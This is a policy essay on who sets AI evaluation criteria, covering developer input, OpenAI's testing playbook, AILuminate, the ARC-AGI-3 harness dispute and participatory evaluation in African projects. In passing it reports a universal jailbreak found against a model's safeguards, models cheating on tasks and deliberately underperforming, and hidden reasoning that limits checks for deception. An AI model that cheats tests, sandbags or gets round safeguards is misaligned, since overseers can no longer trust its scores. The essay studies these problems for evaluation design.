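Supplementation resembles an exercise OpenAI ran for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The company invited biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much the answers would help an expert or a novice. The experts wrote the tasks, but OpenAI had decided to use the scores to check its own claims about how far the model could help a novice. In Adan and colleagues' terms, the experts had content authority but very little framework authority.

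Outside testers have the most freedom in robustness work, and the Forum names METR and Apollo Research as examples. The developer can still supply part of the criteria. For attacks on safeguards, the Forum suggests giving testers a written policy that defines acceptable and unacceptable content. Testers who use it choose the attacks, but the company defines what counts as a failure. When the UK institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that repeatedly got past them, and demonstrated it on malicious requests that OpenAI had provided.

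The Forum also leaves developers to decide which functions to use, when, and in what depth. It suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold. But the developer's internal team usually makes the first judgement of how far the model is from the threshold, so a mistake there could also lead the company to order the kind of assessment least likely to reveal it.

### What OpenAI wants settled

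OpenAI published its playbook on 29 May 2026. It is mainly guidance on what evaluators should report, and it contains no formal agreement for the two sides to sign before a test. Much of what it wants in the report, however, is impossible to add afterwards. The most important item is the claim that the test should support, because each claim calls for a different set-up:

- *The model can do a certain kind of task.* The evaluator uses the strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have.
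- *One model is better than another.* The tasks, scoring and budget stay the same for both. So does the harness, unless the evaluator picks a fixed set of harnesses in advance.
- *The safeguards hold.* The evaluator mounts the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary, within a defined budget.

An evaluator who decides late what claim a test should support can easily end up with evidence for the wrong one. For example, testing a chatbot with a few crude prompts can show only that it resists crude attacks. To show that it resists experts, someone has to attack it as an expert would, with custom software if necessary.

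OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for problems that distort scores, including refusals, faulty tasks, leaked answers, cheating and deliberate underperformance. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, for example, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how confirmed cases affected the scoring. It does not specify who should write the rule for scoring these cases, or require anyone to write it before seeing the results, although a rule that can halve a score seems like one that should be set in advance.

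In return for elicitation advice, OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This is reasonable, since many customers will use the models that way, and it can improve a test of a single model. OpenAI has more to gain from its other proposal, which is to use the open-source version of Codex as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents. It trains its models to work with the same memory features that Codex uses, so the comparison may favour them over a competitor's.

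The playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment (a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend), a large gap that OpenAI points out in a footnote. The advice about harnesses therefore applies best to tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

### AILuminate, a test written with the companies it grades

Employees of AI developers did more than advise on AILuminate; they helped to write the rules. The affiliations in the paper by Ghosh and colleagues give a fair idea of who took part. The companies include Nvidia, Meta, Google, Qualcomm and Sony AI. Many of the other participants came from universities such as Oxford and ETH Zurich. The list also includes people from the research institute RAND, NASA, the civic-technology group Tattle and the European Commission's AI Office.

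The group could learn from version 0.5, which MLCommons released in 2024. Its creators identified weaknesses that could give people a false sense of safety. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0. Many more weaknesses were found over the following months, and some had no known remedy. The wide membership therefore helped repair the test, but the repairs alone do not show that developers' employees contributed anything that academics could not have.

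Developers' employees helped shape the framework through the working group, which chose the hazards and defined what counted as a violation. Much of the content came from suppliers that MLCommons hired to write prompts.

Companies can read the definitions used to test their models, and some companies helped write those definitions, but they cannot see the official prompts or the list of jury models.

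This kind of secrecy prevents a company from training its chatbot on the test questions, but it doesn't fix criteria that are too lenient, such as the rule that lets medical advice pass if it carries a disclaimer. Competition between the companies offers some protection, because Google's staff have no reason to accept a rule that favours Meta. But Google and Meta may both accept a rule that every chatbot can easily satisfy, so opposition to such rules has to come from members with no chatbot to sell. Consensus lets those members withhold agreement until the rules are stricter, though it also lets a company block stricter rules.

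AILuminate's grading scale looks more like a compromise than industry capture. The top grade allows at most one violating answer in every thousand, so developers evidently did not get everything a lenient industry might want. The grades below it are relative and move with the industry.

### When the tested company finds the faults

Developers are also good at finding broken tests, because their engineers look closely at the problems their models fail. The best-documented cases come from coding benchmarks, not safety tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix for each problem, and a program runs test cases to check whether the fix works.

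In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. This can happen when a test case depends on a detail the task never mentioned, such as a function's name. Those 82 problems are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the problems OpenAI did not audit may have faults too. OpenAI has also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, are broken.

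OpenAI was auditing a test that ranked its own models. Auditors who check only the problems that models fail will mostly find faults that lower the models' scores. Faults that raise scores, where a test case accepts a wrong solution, are more likely to be in problems that models pass, which the 59.4% figure does not cover.

The audit also gave reason to discount high scores, because the company found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. SWE-bench Verified had these faults even though OpenAI had helped to produce it in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, so developers' involvement does not guarantee a sound benchmark.

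Safety tests could contain similar mistakes, but many would be harder to prove. A programmer can prove that a coding test is faulty by showing that it rejects a correct fix. If a developer complains that a scorer has wrongly marked an answer about self-harm as dangerous, the dispute may come down to what "dangerous" means, and the developer's technical knowledge is much less useful for settling that.

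### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents the games as a way to study how agents explore unfamiliar environments and infer what they are supposed to do. They measure capability by comparing a model's efficiency with that of human players. The non-profit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3 and had a long disagreement with OpenAI in 2026 about the harness.

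ARC Prize began by giving every model the same plain harness because, The Decoder reports, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software around it. In an experiment with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

After OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the plain harness, OpenAI's staff looked at what the model was doing. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion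 with compaction, Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a reply from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

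In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on private games using two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's memory features, so the model retains its reasoning and compacts long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

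| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. There is strong evidence that the adapter elicits more of what Astra can already do. Its memory features contain no knowledge of the games, and the better result cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra with the adapter beat its best Standard result by 34 points. A test that makes an agent forget its plans after every move may be a poor guide to how the agent will behave for a customer whose software retains them.

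The higher score also cannot be compared with older ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra look almost 13 times better. On the same harness Astra scored 62.7%, about 8 times Sol's score, and the rest of the apparent gain comes from changing the test.

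Critics disagree about how open the adapter is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, whereas The Next Web points out that it relies on documented features any programmer can use. Any customer can turn on those features for an OpenAI model, but a rival would have to build equivalents for its own. ARC Prize also cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. This matters more for safety than for puzzles, because an evaluator looking for deception would be relying on reasoning it could not read.

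ARC Prize now publishes both results with separate labels, which settles the part of the dispute that came from using one score for two purposes. Readers can use the Standard score to compare companies and the other to see what Astra can do with its maker's tools. The labels don't settle which score should go in the headline. On its launch page, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's president as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity, a finding from the adapter runs.

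Two scores are also not enough when a test has to lead to a decision. If a hacking test gave the same results and a company had to add safeguards at 80%, Astra would be below the threshold on one harness and far above it on the other. For that decision, the higher score seems the right one to use, because an attacker would use the memory features too. Somebody would have to write this into the criteria before the test, when neither side knew which harness would help it.

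### Which benefits need a shared decision

OpenAI had no vote on any of this. It found a fault, published its evidence and argued with ARC Prize, which accepted part of the argument but also kept its original harness. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, but its testing policy gives donors no influence over methods and no special access to the private games, and it bars staff with an interest in a company from decisions about testing it. This separation is clearer than the one at FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for. ARC Prize hasn't followed its policy perfectly, since the policy caps spending at $10,000 per run and every Astra run in the table cost more. Still, OpenAI's most useful contribution was an explanation, which ARC Prize could use without giving up control.

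The same applies to most advice about elicitation and safeguards. The AI Security Institute writes, reviews and approves its experiments before it starts working with a model, and also drafts the format of the report. It leaves the final prompts and settings open so it can adjust them once it has access. It wants a great deal of information from companies and guarantees that they will not log its tests, but it does not intend to reveal its full method to them.

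An evaluator cannot so easily get candid advice from a company that would prefer a low score. OpenAI had good reason to explain why Sol was doing badly at puzzles. If the test had measured help with bioweapons, and a high score would have delayed the launch, OpenAI could have gained by not mentioning two settings. Giving the company a share in the decision would only make this problem worse. It helps more if the evaluator can compare the company's advice with how it runs the model in its own products, which is a good argument for OpenAI's suggestion of Codex as a minimum.

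Fixing faulty test items requires even less involvement from the developer, because a company can submit the item with its evidence for the evaluator to check. The gpt-oss experiment is a harder case, because when only the developer has the machines and staff to run a test, it will control much of what happens whatever the contract says. Outsiders could still decide beforehand what result would count as dangerous and leave the developer to run the test.

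The case for deciding criteria jointly with developers is strongest for danger thresholds and the actions that should follow when a model crosses them. The AI Security Institute wants a common framework that sets these thresholds and specifies what companies should do to reduce the risk. As long as testing is voluntary, a company can respond to an evaluator's announcement that its model has crossed a threshold by saying it never agreed to that threshold. Getting the company's agreement beforehand secures a commitment that technical advice cannot replace. A law could impose the same commitment without the company's consent, so agreement is needed because the company can refuse, not because of what it knows about measurement.

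A developer and an evaluator can agree on the consequences of a finding without agreeing on the indicators. For example, a company could promise to delay a release if an evaluator finds that its model gives novices substantial help with a bioweapon, and let the evaluator choose the tasks, harness and scoring. Companies may be reluctant to make that promise because they would be committing to act on a test they had not seen.

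## The case for including users and affected communities

A developer and an evaluator can agree on a test without consulting the people the model might harm, such as a job applicant it rejects or a pensioner cheated by a scammer who uses it. People who want to include these groups make two separate arguments.

One argument for including users and affected communities is that safety criteria depend on values. Evaluators can measure how often a chatbot does something, but not whether that behaviour is a harm. If a chatbot ends the conversation and gives a helpline number whenever somebody mentions suicide, the company's lawyers may consider this safe, while someone who needed to talk may feel abandoned. They could agree on every fact about the chatbot's behaviour and still disagree about whether it should pass. Thresholds raise the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide how many bad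 answers are tolerable, and the people who will receive those answers have a fair claim to a say.

The other argument is that people who use a system, or live with its decisions, see conditions that its developer and evaluators don't. Adan and colleagues looked at three projects that tested AI safety in African languages. Only one introduced risks that people had defined from African circumstances, and it did so because Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing. In another, an international test in ten languages, some models gave partial instructions for harmful acts in Kiswahili despite adding a disclaimer. A scorer who looks for disclaimers and can't read Kiswahili would probably miss the instructions.

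*Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) uses names from earlier research for these arguments. An instrumental reason for participation is that it improves the result, and a normative reason is that inclusion is valuable in itself. The difference matters when somebody checks whether participation worked, because finding that users raised no harm the experts had missed would weaken the instrumental case but not the normative one.

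The normative case for giving affected people a say doesn't establish how much say they should have. These people also disagree with one another. For example, a stricter rule on medical answers may protect one patient from a wrong dosage but leave another, who can't afford a doctor, without any advice.

### Participatory evaluation

Programme evaluators have argued about such questions for decades. In participatory evaluation, people with a stake in the result help to design the evaluation or carry it out. *Framing Participatory Evaluation* (1998), by J. Bradley Cousins and Elizabeth Whitmore, identifies two traditions that use this name.

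In practical participatory evaluation, the evaluator works with the people who run a programme to make the findings useful, on the theory that managers and staff are more likely to act on an evaluation they helped to produce. Transformative participatory evaluation is meant to change who has power. It grew largely out of community development and adult education in poorer countries, and part of its purpose is for participants to learn and gain control.

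A hospital that asks its nurses to help test a triage chatbot before buying it is using practical participation. Transformative participation would let patients who speak little English decide what counts as a dangerous answer, and enable them to repeat the test after the hospital updates the software.

Cousins and Whitmore also described any collaborative evaluation along three dimensions:

- *Control.* Technical decisions may rest with the evaluator, with the participants, or with both.
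- *Selection of stakeholders.* The evaluator may invite only the main users of the findings, or every group with a legitimate interest.
- *Depth of participation.* Participants may answer a few questions, or take part at every stage from design to reporting.

On their account, evaluators and participants share control in both traditions, and participants are deeply involved. The traditions differ mainly in who takes part, since the practical kind is limited to the main users while the transformative kind is open to everyone with a legitimate interest.

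The dimensions can vary separately, so considering each one helps in assessing claims that an AI test was "participatory". AILuminate's working group did well on control and depth, since its members chose the hazards by consensus and wrote the definitions. Anyone could join, but an open invitation tends to select people whose employers let them accept it, such as Google engineers. Care workers have no paid time for a technical working group, so a group that wants them has to look for them and pay them.

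### The dispute over empowerment evaluation

David Fetterman went further in 1993 when, as president of the American Evaluation Association, he proposed "empowerment evaluation", in which the people involved in a programme evaluate it themselves and a professional evaluator coaches them. In a common version, they first agree on the programme's mission. They then list its most important activities, rate each from 1 to 10, and explain their ratings to one another. Finally, they set goals and decide what evidence would show progress. Fetterman wanted the process to improve the programme and to make participants better able to run their own affairs.

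Daniel Stufflebeam, who had led the writing of American standards for evaluation, replied in 1994 that this was not evaluation. In his view, an evaluator's job is to determine a programme's merit or worth, and helping people to help themselves may be admirable but is a different service. He particularly worried about evaluators who let clients choose the evidence and edit the report, because the clients could then present a flattering account of themselves under a professional's name.

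Michael Scriven, the inventor of goal-free evaluation, was less critical of part of the idea. He thought competent staff should be able to evaluate their own work, and welcomed anything that taught them how. But he thought the method did little to control bias, and that self-evaluation needs an outside evaluation to check it.

Fetterman answered that people who depend on a programme are often harsher about it than outsiders, because they want it to work. The coach is still there to ask for evidence. He also argued that a programme's merit changes over time, so a group that keeps assessing itself may learn more than one that is judged once. He had never proposed abolishing outside evaluation, and thought that it and self-evaluation could strengthen each other.

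By the end, Fetterman and Scriven were closer than their tone suggests, since both accepted self-evaluation alongside an outside check. In 2006, Robin Miller and Rebecca Campbell reviewed 47 published cases of empowerment evaluation and found that practitioners varied widely in how far they followed its principles. Practitioners also put little emphasis on empowering the people whom the programmes served, and often seem to have empowered the staff instead.

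How far Stufflebeam's objection applies to AI depends on who does the self-evaluating. It applies in full when a developer's employees assess their own model, because the company has a product to sell. Tenants who test a chatbot that their landlord uses to handle repairs, by contrast, gain nothing from a false pass. They may gain from a false fail, if it gets them a human to talk to, and the loudest tenant may not speak for the rest. Both problems can bias the results, but not in the developer's favour, and an outside evaluator can check for them.

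### Four levels between a worry and a number

Supporters of participation still have to say which decisions lay people should help to make. A framework by Hanna Wallach and colleagues, based on measurement theory in the social sciences, helps by separating four things that AI researchers often conflate. Nguyen and colleagues, who include Wallach, apply it to erasure, a harm in which an AI system talks as though a social group did not exist or did not matter.

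- *Background concept.* This is the loose collection of ideas that people have about erasure, many of which conflict.
- *Systematized concept.* This is a precise definition. One by Corvi and colleagues lists twelve patterns of speech, which include denying that a group exists, treating two groups as the same, playing down a group's persecution, and arguing that a group should get no special treatment.
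- *Instrument.* This is whatever applies the definition to real answers, such as a guide for human raters or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.
- *Measurements.* These are the results, for example the percentage of answers that contain at least one of the twelve patterns.

In a hypothetical evaluation, raters find a pattern listed in the definition in 30 of 1,000 answers, a rate of 3%. In 18 of those 30, the only pattern is an argument against special treatment. Some people consider that argument harmful, because a wheelchair user who gets no special treatment may not be able to enter a building, while others consider it ordinary fairness. If the definition drops that pattern, the rate falls to 1.2%, even though the model's answers are the same. With a threshold of 2%, the model passes only if the definition leaves out the disputed pattern.

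Statisticians cannot settle that dispute, and people can take part in it without understanding classifiers, so Nguyen and colleagues think the systematized concept is a good place for lay participation. They complain that AI researchers often go directly from a vague concept such as "toxicity" to an instrument, which leaves the actual definition in a rating guide that only specialists can examine. Writing the definition down separately lets other people challenge it.

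Workshops are too slow to repeat for every new model, but once participants have debated a definition, software can apply it to thousands of answers from any number of models.

However, participation at that level alone would not be enough. Adan and colleagues report that the automated judges in the July 2025 joint test of AI agents were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Even when a community gets the definition it wants, a judge that misreads its language can apply that definition wrongly. Native speakers therefore also need to participate at the level of the instrument, where they can compare the judge's marks with their own.

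The four levels end with a number, but a safety test has to give a verdict, so somebody must choose a threshold. The argument from values applies to that choice at least as strongly as it does to the definition. A statistician can tell people how uncertain the 3% is, but whether 3% is acceptable depends on what they are willing to tolerate.

### Whether different groups want different criteria

If everybody wanted the same criteria, participation would add legitimacy and some cost but change few results. Nguyen and colleagues offer some direct evidence on whether people do want the same criteria. In six workshops, 23 participants described where they thought erasure happens, made up their own examples and wrote their own definitions. They then sorted sample statements into erasure, other harm and no harm, and reviewed the twelve patterns.

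The participants mostly agreed with the experts, and many of their examples matched the patterns. They also disputed some of the boundaries and found gaps that suggested a broader definition. The agreement is more convincing because the participants gave their own views as well as reacting to a finished list. It suggests that careful experts can work out most of a definition without help, so it only modestly supports the argument from knowledge.

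The researchers had already chosen erasure as the harm to study and brought a definition of it to the workshops, so the workshops did not test whether participants would have made it a priority. The researchers also kept the authority to decide what to change. Five of the six held posts at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI systems. On Cousins and Whitmore's scale, participants were fairly deeply involved in one decision but did not control any decision.

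Professionals answered similar questions in a larger exercise, which used a Delphi survey. In this kind of survey, panel members give their views, see a summary of the answers and then answer again, so they can change their minds without facing one another. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the Evals-Consensus project, which planned such a survey about evaluation practices and registered its protocol in advance. The survey reportedly had two rounds and 121 participants in four groups: laboratories, auditors, regulators, and academics together with civil society.

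The survey's groupings limit what it can show about affected communities. Users have no group of their own. Civil society shares a group with academics, so a disagreement between a patients' organisation and a professor would look like noise within that group rather than a split between groups.

The choice of questions may narrow the range of views further. Panel members can rate only the items they are given, unless the organisers also invite new proposals. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices that supplied material for a Delphi survey, apparently the one mentioned above. The reviewers warn that they relied on highly cited work and may have under-represented "emerging or marginal perspectives".

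Evals-Consensus published its first guidance after the survey and a public consultation. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance calls on evaluators to adopt shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a statement of support. Their agreement is useful, since a laboratory and a regulator could easily have disagreed about reporting. But professional consensus on how to document a test is weak evidence about which harms to test for, because people can agree on documentation and still disagree completely about harms.

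Government discussions of evaluation methods tend to involve the same people. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that the international network of government institutes met in San Diego in 2025 to build consensus on best practice in evaluation, through technical workshops and exchanges with researchers and industry.

Some of the people left out may not mind. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, in which 56% of Americans trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI. This is a reason not to assume that everyone wants to take part, but it doesn't show that people would accept whatever definition the experts produce. People could trust experts to write a rule and still want them to consult others first.

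### Whether taking part confers a say

The PAAI study by Adan and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on what participants get. The researchers searched public documents for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They started with over 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

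For each project, they asked who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. They then judged the African participants' independence, meaning how far those participants could choose a target, run the test, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

| Who decided the design | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of African participants |
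|---|---|---|---|
| Others | Others | Multilingual joint test | None |
| Others | Others | Fetal ultrasound study, herbal medicine study | Not assessed |
| Shared | Others | Kenya's part in the joint test of agents | Minimal |
| African team | Others | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African team | Partly the African team | Lelapa | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird, SAfriSenti | High |
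| African team | No models run | Critique of a medical benchmark, review of AI in African higher education | Over the analysis only |

The ultrasound study shows that people can contribute data and still have little role in the rest of the research. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions became co-authors for collecting them, but none of them is credited with designing the evaluation or analysing the results. A shortage of computers can't explain this, because the whole study ran on one consumer-grade graphics card.

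At the other end, Sunbird in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa controlled their own benchmarks, which measured capability rather than safety. Sunbird's tested speech recognition, and SAfriSenti's tested sentiment detection. Sunbird had a philanthropic grant. SAfriSenti had no outside funding and used university hardware, some rented computing and volunteer annotators. A highly independent benchmark can therefore be fairly cheap, at least if it is small.

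Uhura falls in between. An African research community designed the benchmark, which consists of questions on science and truthfulness translated from English. OpenAI provided free credits for running it, and the models tested included OpenAI's own. The team had full authority over the design, but OpenAI could have declined to renew the credits.

When the African team lacked full control of a project's resources, the project reached partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so, as they acknowledge, a team that can't run its test will score low by definition. The more informative finding is how often teams controlled the design but not the resources.

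### Kenya's two exercises

To find out whether these patterns are specific to Africa, the researchers also coded the roles of all ten members of the international network in its three published joint tests. These were a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and the test of AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the last test, so there are 29 records, each covering one institute's role in one test.

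In February, Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. The members discussed the harm categories together, but Singapore wrote the annotators' guide, built the tool to calculate the metrics and ran the multilingual tests on its own platform. In terms of the four levels, the members shared the background concept, and Singapore turned it into an instrument.

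By July, Kenya was designing tasks, and only one other institute outside the leadership contributed new ones. This gave Kenya real influence over content, since models were now tested on scams that matter to Kenyans. But the lead institute ran those tasks, and its instruments scored them. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya had no record of running a model.

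Even a good fraud task can produce a bad result if the answers are scored badly. A judge that reads Kiswahili poorly may pass an answer that would help a scammer. The records show that the people most likely to notice such an error had no authority over the judge, though this doesn't prove that Kenyan control of the scoring would have made it more accurate.

In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Belonging to that group seems to matter more than wealth in explaining who ran the models. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running one in any of the exercises either. It translated, annotated and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili.

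The study has serious limits. It relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everybody else's, so other participants may have played roles that the reports omit. Documents also can't show whether Kenya and Canada asked to run models or were happy to leave it to others. The twelve projects are not a representative sample, and they include two of the three joint exercises, so the comparison is not an independent check on the African results.

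A more important limit for the argument about affected communities is that Kenya's institute is a government body with technical staff. It probably knows more about mobile-phone fraud in Nairobi than an institute in London does, but including it is not the same as including the people who lost money. The study shows that a national institute can take part without gaining authority over the rules, and a tenants' association seems unlikely to do better on the same terms.

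### Token participation

This is good evidence for the complaint that participation is often for show. Nguyen and colleagues similarly observe that participants in AI research as a whole are usually consulted but have no continuing influence. They mention STELA, a four-stage process for finding out a community's norms, in which the community takes part in only one stage.

Token participation may be worse than none. An evaluator who holds a workshop and ignores what participants say can claim that the community was involved, instead of defending the criteria on their merits as an evaluator who consulted nobody would have to. Readers will then give the criteria more credit than they deserve. Stufflebeam worried about flattering reports under a professional's name, and a similar problem arises when a professional's report carries the community's name.

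Adan and colleagues propose conditions that an outsider could check. Each participant in a joint test would lead at least one harm category or family of tasks, including its metrics and scoring. Participants would get direct access to models on written, multi-year terms, and could publish separately and keep using the tools they helped to build. Someone would also check the automated judges in each language. Kenya's part in the July exercise mostly falls short of these conditions, because Kenya contributed tasks but led no strand and set no scoring.

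These conditions suit institutes better than ordinary people, most of whom don't want to run a model. For a workshop, it might be more realistic to require the evaluator to publish what participants asked for, what it changed and why it rejected the rest. OpenAI kept such a record for the experts who reviewed its gpt-oss experiment, and residents could reasonably expect the same. Medicine has longer experience with such arrangements, since patients have helped choose the outcomes that some clinical trials measure.

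### What lay people can and cannot judge

Most people can't tell whether a test harness is discarding a model's reasoning or how many tokens a hacking test needs. Someone who knows little about measurement may also ask for an indicator that sounds demanding but is easy to satisfy, such as "no dangerous answers", which a chatbot can meet by refusing to answer anything.

The four levels answer part of this objection, because people can argue about a definition without technical skill. But a single setting often involves both technical and moral choices. For example, MLCommons tuned its jury of models to let few violations through and accepted more false alarms in return. For a teenager asking about contraception, a false alarm might mean that developers train the chatbot to stop giving sound advice, while for someone in an abusive relationship, a missed violation might be much worse.

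An evaluator can explain such a choice to lay people in ordinary language. To use invented figures, one setting might miss 2 dangerous answers in 100 and wrongly flag 15 safe ones, while another misses 8 and wrongly flags 3. People can sensibly prefer one setting without knowing how the jury works. But they depend on the evaluator to notice the choice and describe it fairly, which gives the evaluator considerable power over their answer.

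### Secrets

It is harder to involve the public in designing tests of biological and cyber risk, because attackers can use a detailed test as a guide. For example, an evaluator can't invite the public to discuss which steps of pathogen production a model should refuse to explain.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default and publish enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and to repeat it where feasible. The intended readers include individual consumers.

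The best solution seems to be separating the secret parts of a test from the rest. Prompts, expert answers and attack methods can stay confidential. The public can still discuss how much extra help for a novice is too much, how certain an evaluator should be before a release, and whether a company should delay a useful medical model because the same knowledge could help a poisoner. Lay members with a security clearance could review the confidential part and report whether it matches what the public heard, although they may come to think like the officials they work with.

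The affected community is also harder to identify for some risks than for others. Deaf users are the obvious group to consult about a test of how a chatbot treats them, but a pandemic threatens everybody, and the designers of a test can't consult everybody. For such risks, elected governments are the most plausible representatives, though imperfect, and any smaller group has only a weak claim to a special role.

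### Rare disasters and everyday harms

People disagree about whom evaluations should serve. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the current system centres on frontier companies and what their models can do. Other organisations have to decide whether to use those models for hiring, teaching or medical care, but they rarely have the information they need to test them for those uses, and the people affected have even less.

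Tying an evaluation to a particular use of a model makes it much easier to identify whom to include. "People affected by a frontier model" could mean almost anyone, whereas an evaluator can find people who applied for jobs at a particular firm. The same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. The finding would name the users, the people the use might affect and the conditions it covers, and it would not automatically apply to another population.

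The opposing argument is that when attention is scarce, the most severe risks should come first. The February issue of AI Evaluation Digest summarises a post in which Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggests an "80/20" approach to AI policy that concentrates on the worst outcomes, including AI-enabled biological weapons and loss of control. He would give priority to auditing the leading companies and strengthening society's defences. His supporters can say that preventing a disaster that kills a million people should come before fixing a biased hiring tool, however many applicants it treats unfairly.

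How much priority tests for catastrophic risks deserve depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster killing a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and that better tests would cut that chance by a tenth. The tests would save an average of 100 lives a year, which is a strong case for funding them. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the same tests would save an average of one life a year, and protecting 200,000 job applicants from unfair rejection begins to look like a serious competing priority. Nobody knows the true probability to within a factor of 100. Even if somebody did, comparing deaths with unfair rejections would require a value judgement.

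Both sides overstate how clear it is whether work on catastrophes crowds out work on everyday harms. The two can require different expertise, so a virologist who stopped writing bioweapons tests could not readily write tests about hiring instead. They can also be tested together. AILuminate covers both indiscriminate weapons and defamation, and Kenya's fraud tasks were part of a joint test that also covered cybersecurity. Competition for money and political attention is a more plausible way for one to crowd out the other, and state laws show an imbalance. Of the enacted state laws that Kalkar and colleagues describe, only Illinois's requires large frontier developers to undergo regular outside audits, which begin in 2028 and cover catastrophic risk. California's law creates a designation for independent verification organisations but doesn't require anyone to hire one.

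Connecticut's pilot programme has a more promising structure. The state sets the risk standards, and up to five approved organisations assess AI systems against them. Residents can try to influence the state's standards through hearings and elections, and the pilot could cover a benefits chatbot as easily as a bioweapons risk. But residents would have to take part while the state is writing the standards, before anyone hires an evaluator.

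## Does developer input change which indicators are chosen?

An evaluator needs the developer's model, documents and staff to apply standards, no matter who writes them. Kalkar and colleagues say that frontier companies therefore largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and how people interpret the results. This claim about who has power doesn't yet show that any test measured something different as a result.

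Finding a case where a developer's input demonstrably changed the indicators is much harder than describing how it could do so or calculating how large the effect could be.

### From advice to control

A developer rarely has to demand anything. Each of these routes can start with a sensible request, or with no request at all:

- *Striking an indicator.* The developer's staff call a test noisy, and the evaluator drops it.
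- *Narrowing a definition.* In the erasure example, dropping one of twelve patterns cut the measured rate from 3% to 1.2%.
- *Choosing the harness.* Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.
- *Raising a threshold.* A company that writes its own danger thresholds can move them and leave every indicator alone.
- *Limiting time or access.* An evaluator with four days runs the quick tests.
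- *Self-restraint.* An evaluator who hopes for another invitation never proposes the awkward indicator.

A narrower definition can sound reasonable. For example, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) publicly asked NIST to say more about "marginal risk" in its planned testing standard. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, including ones that don't use AI. The Forum reasons that a chatbot adds little danger if a search engine would have given a poisoner the same recipe.

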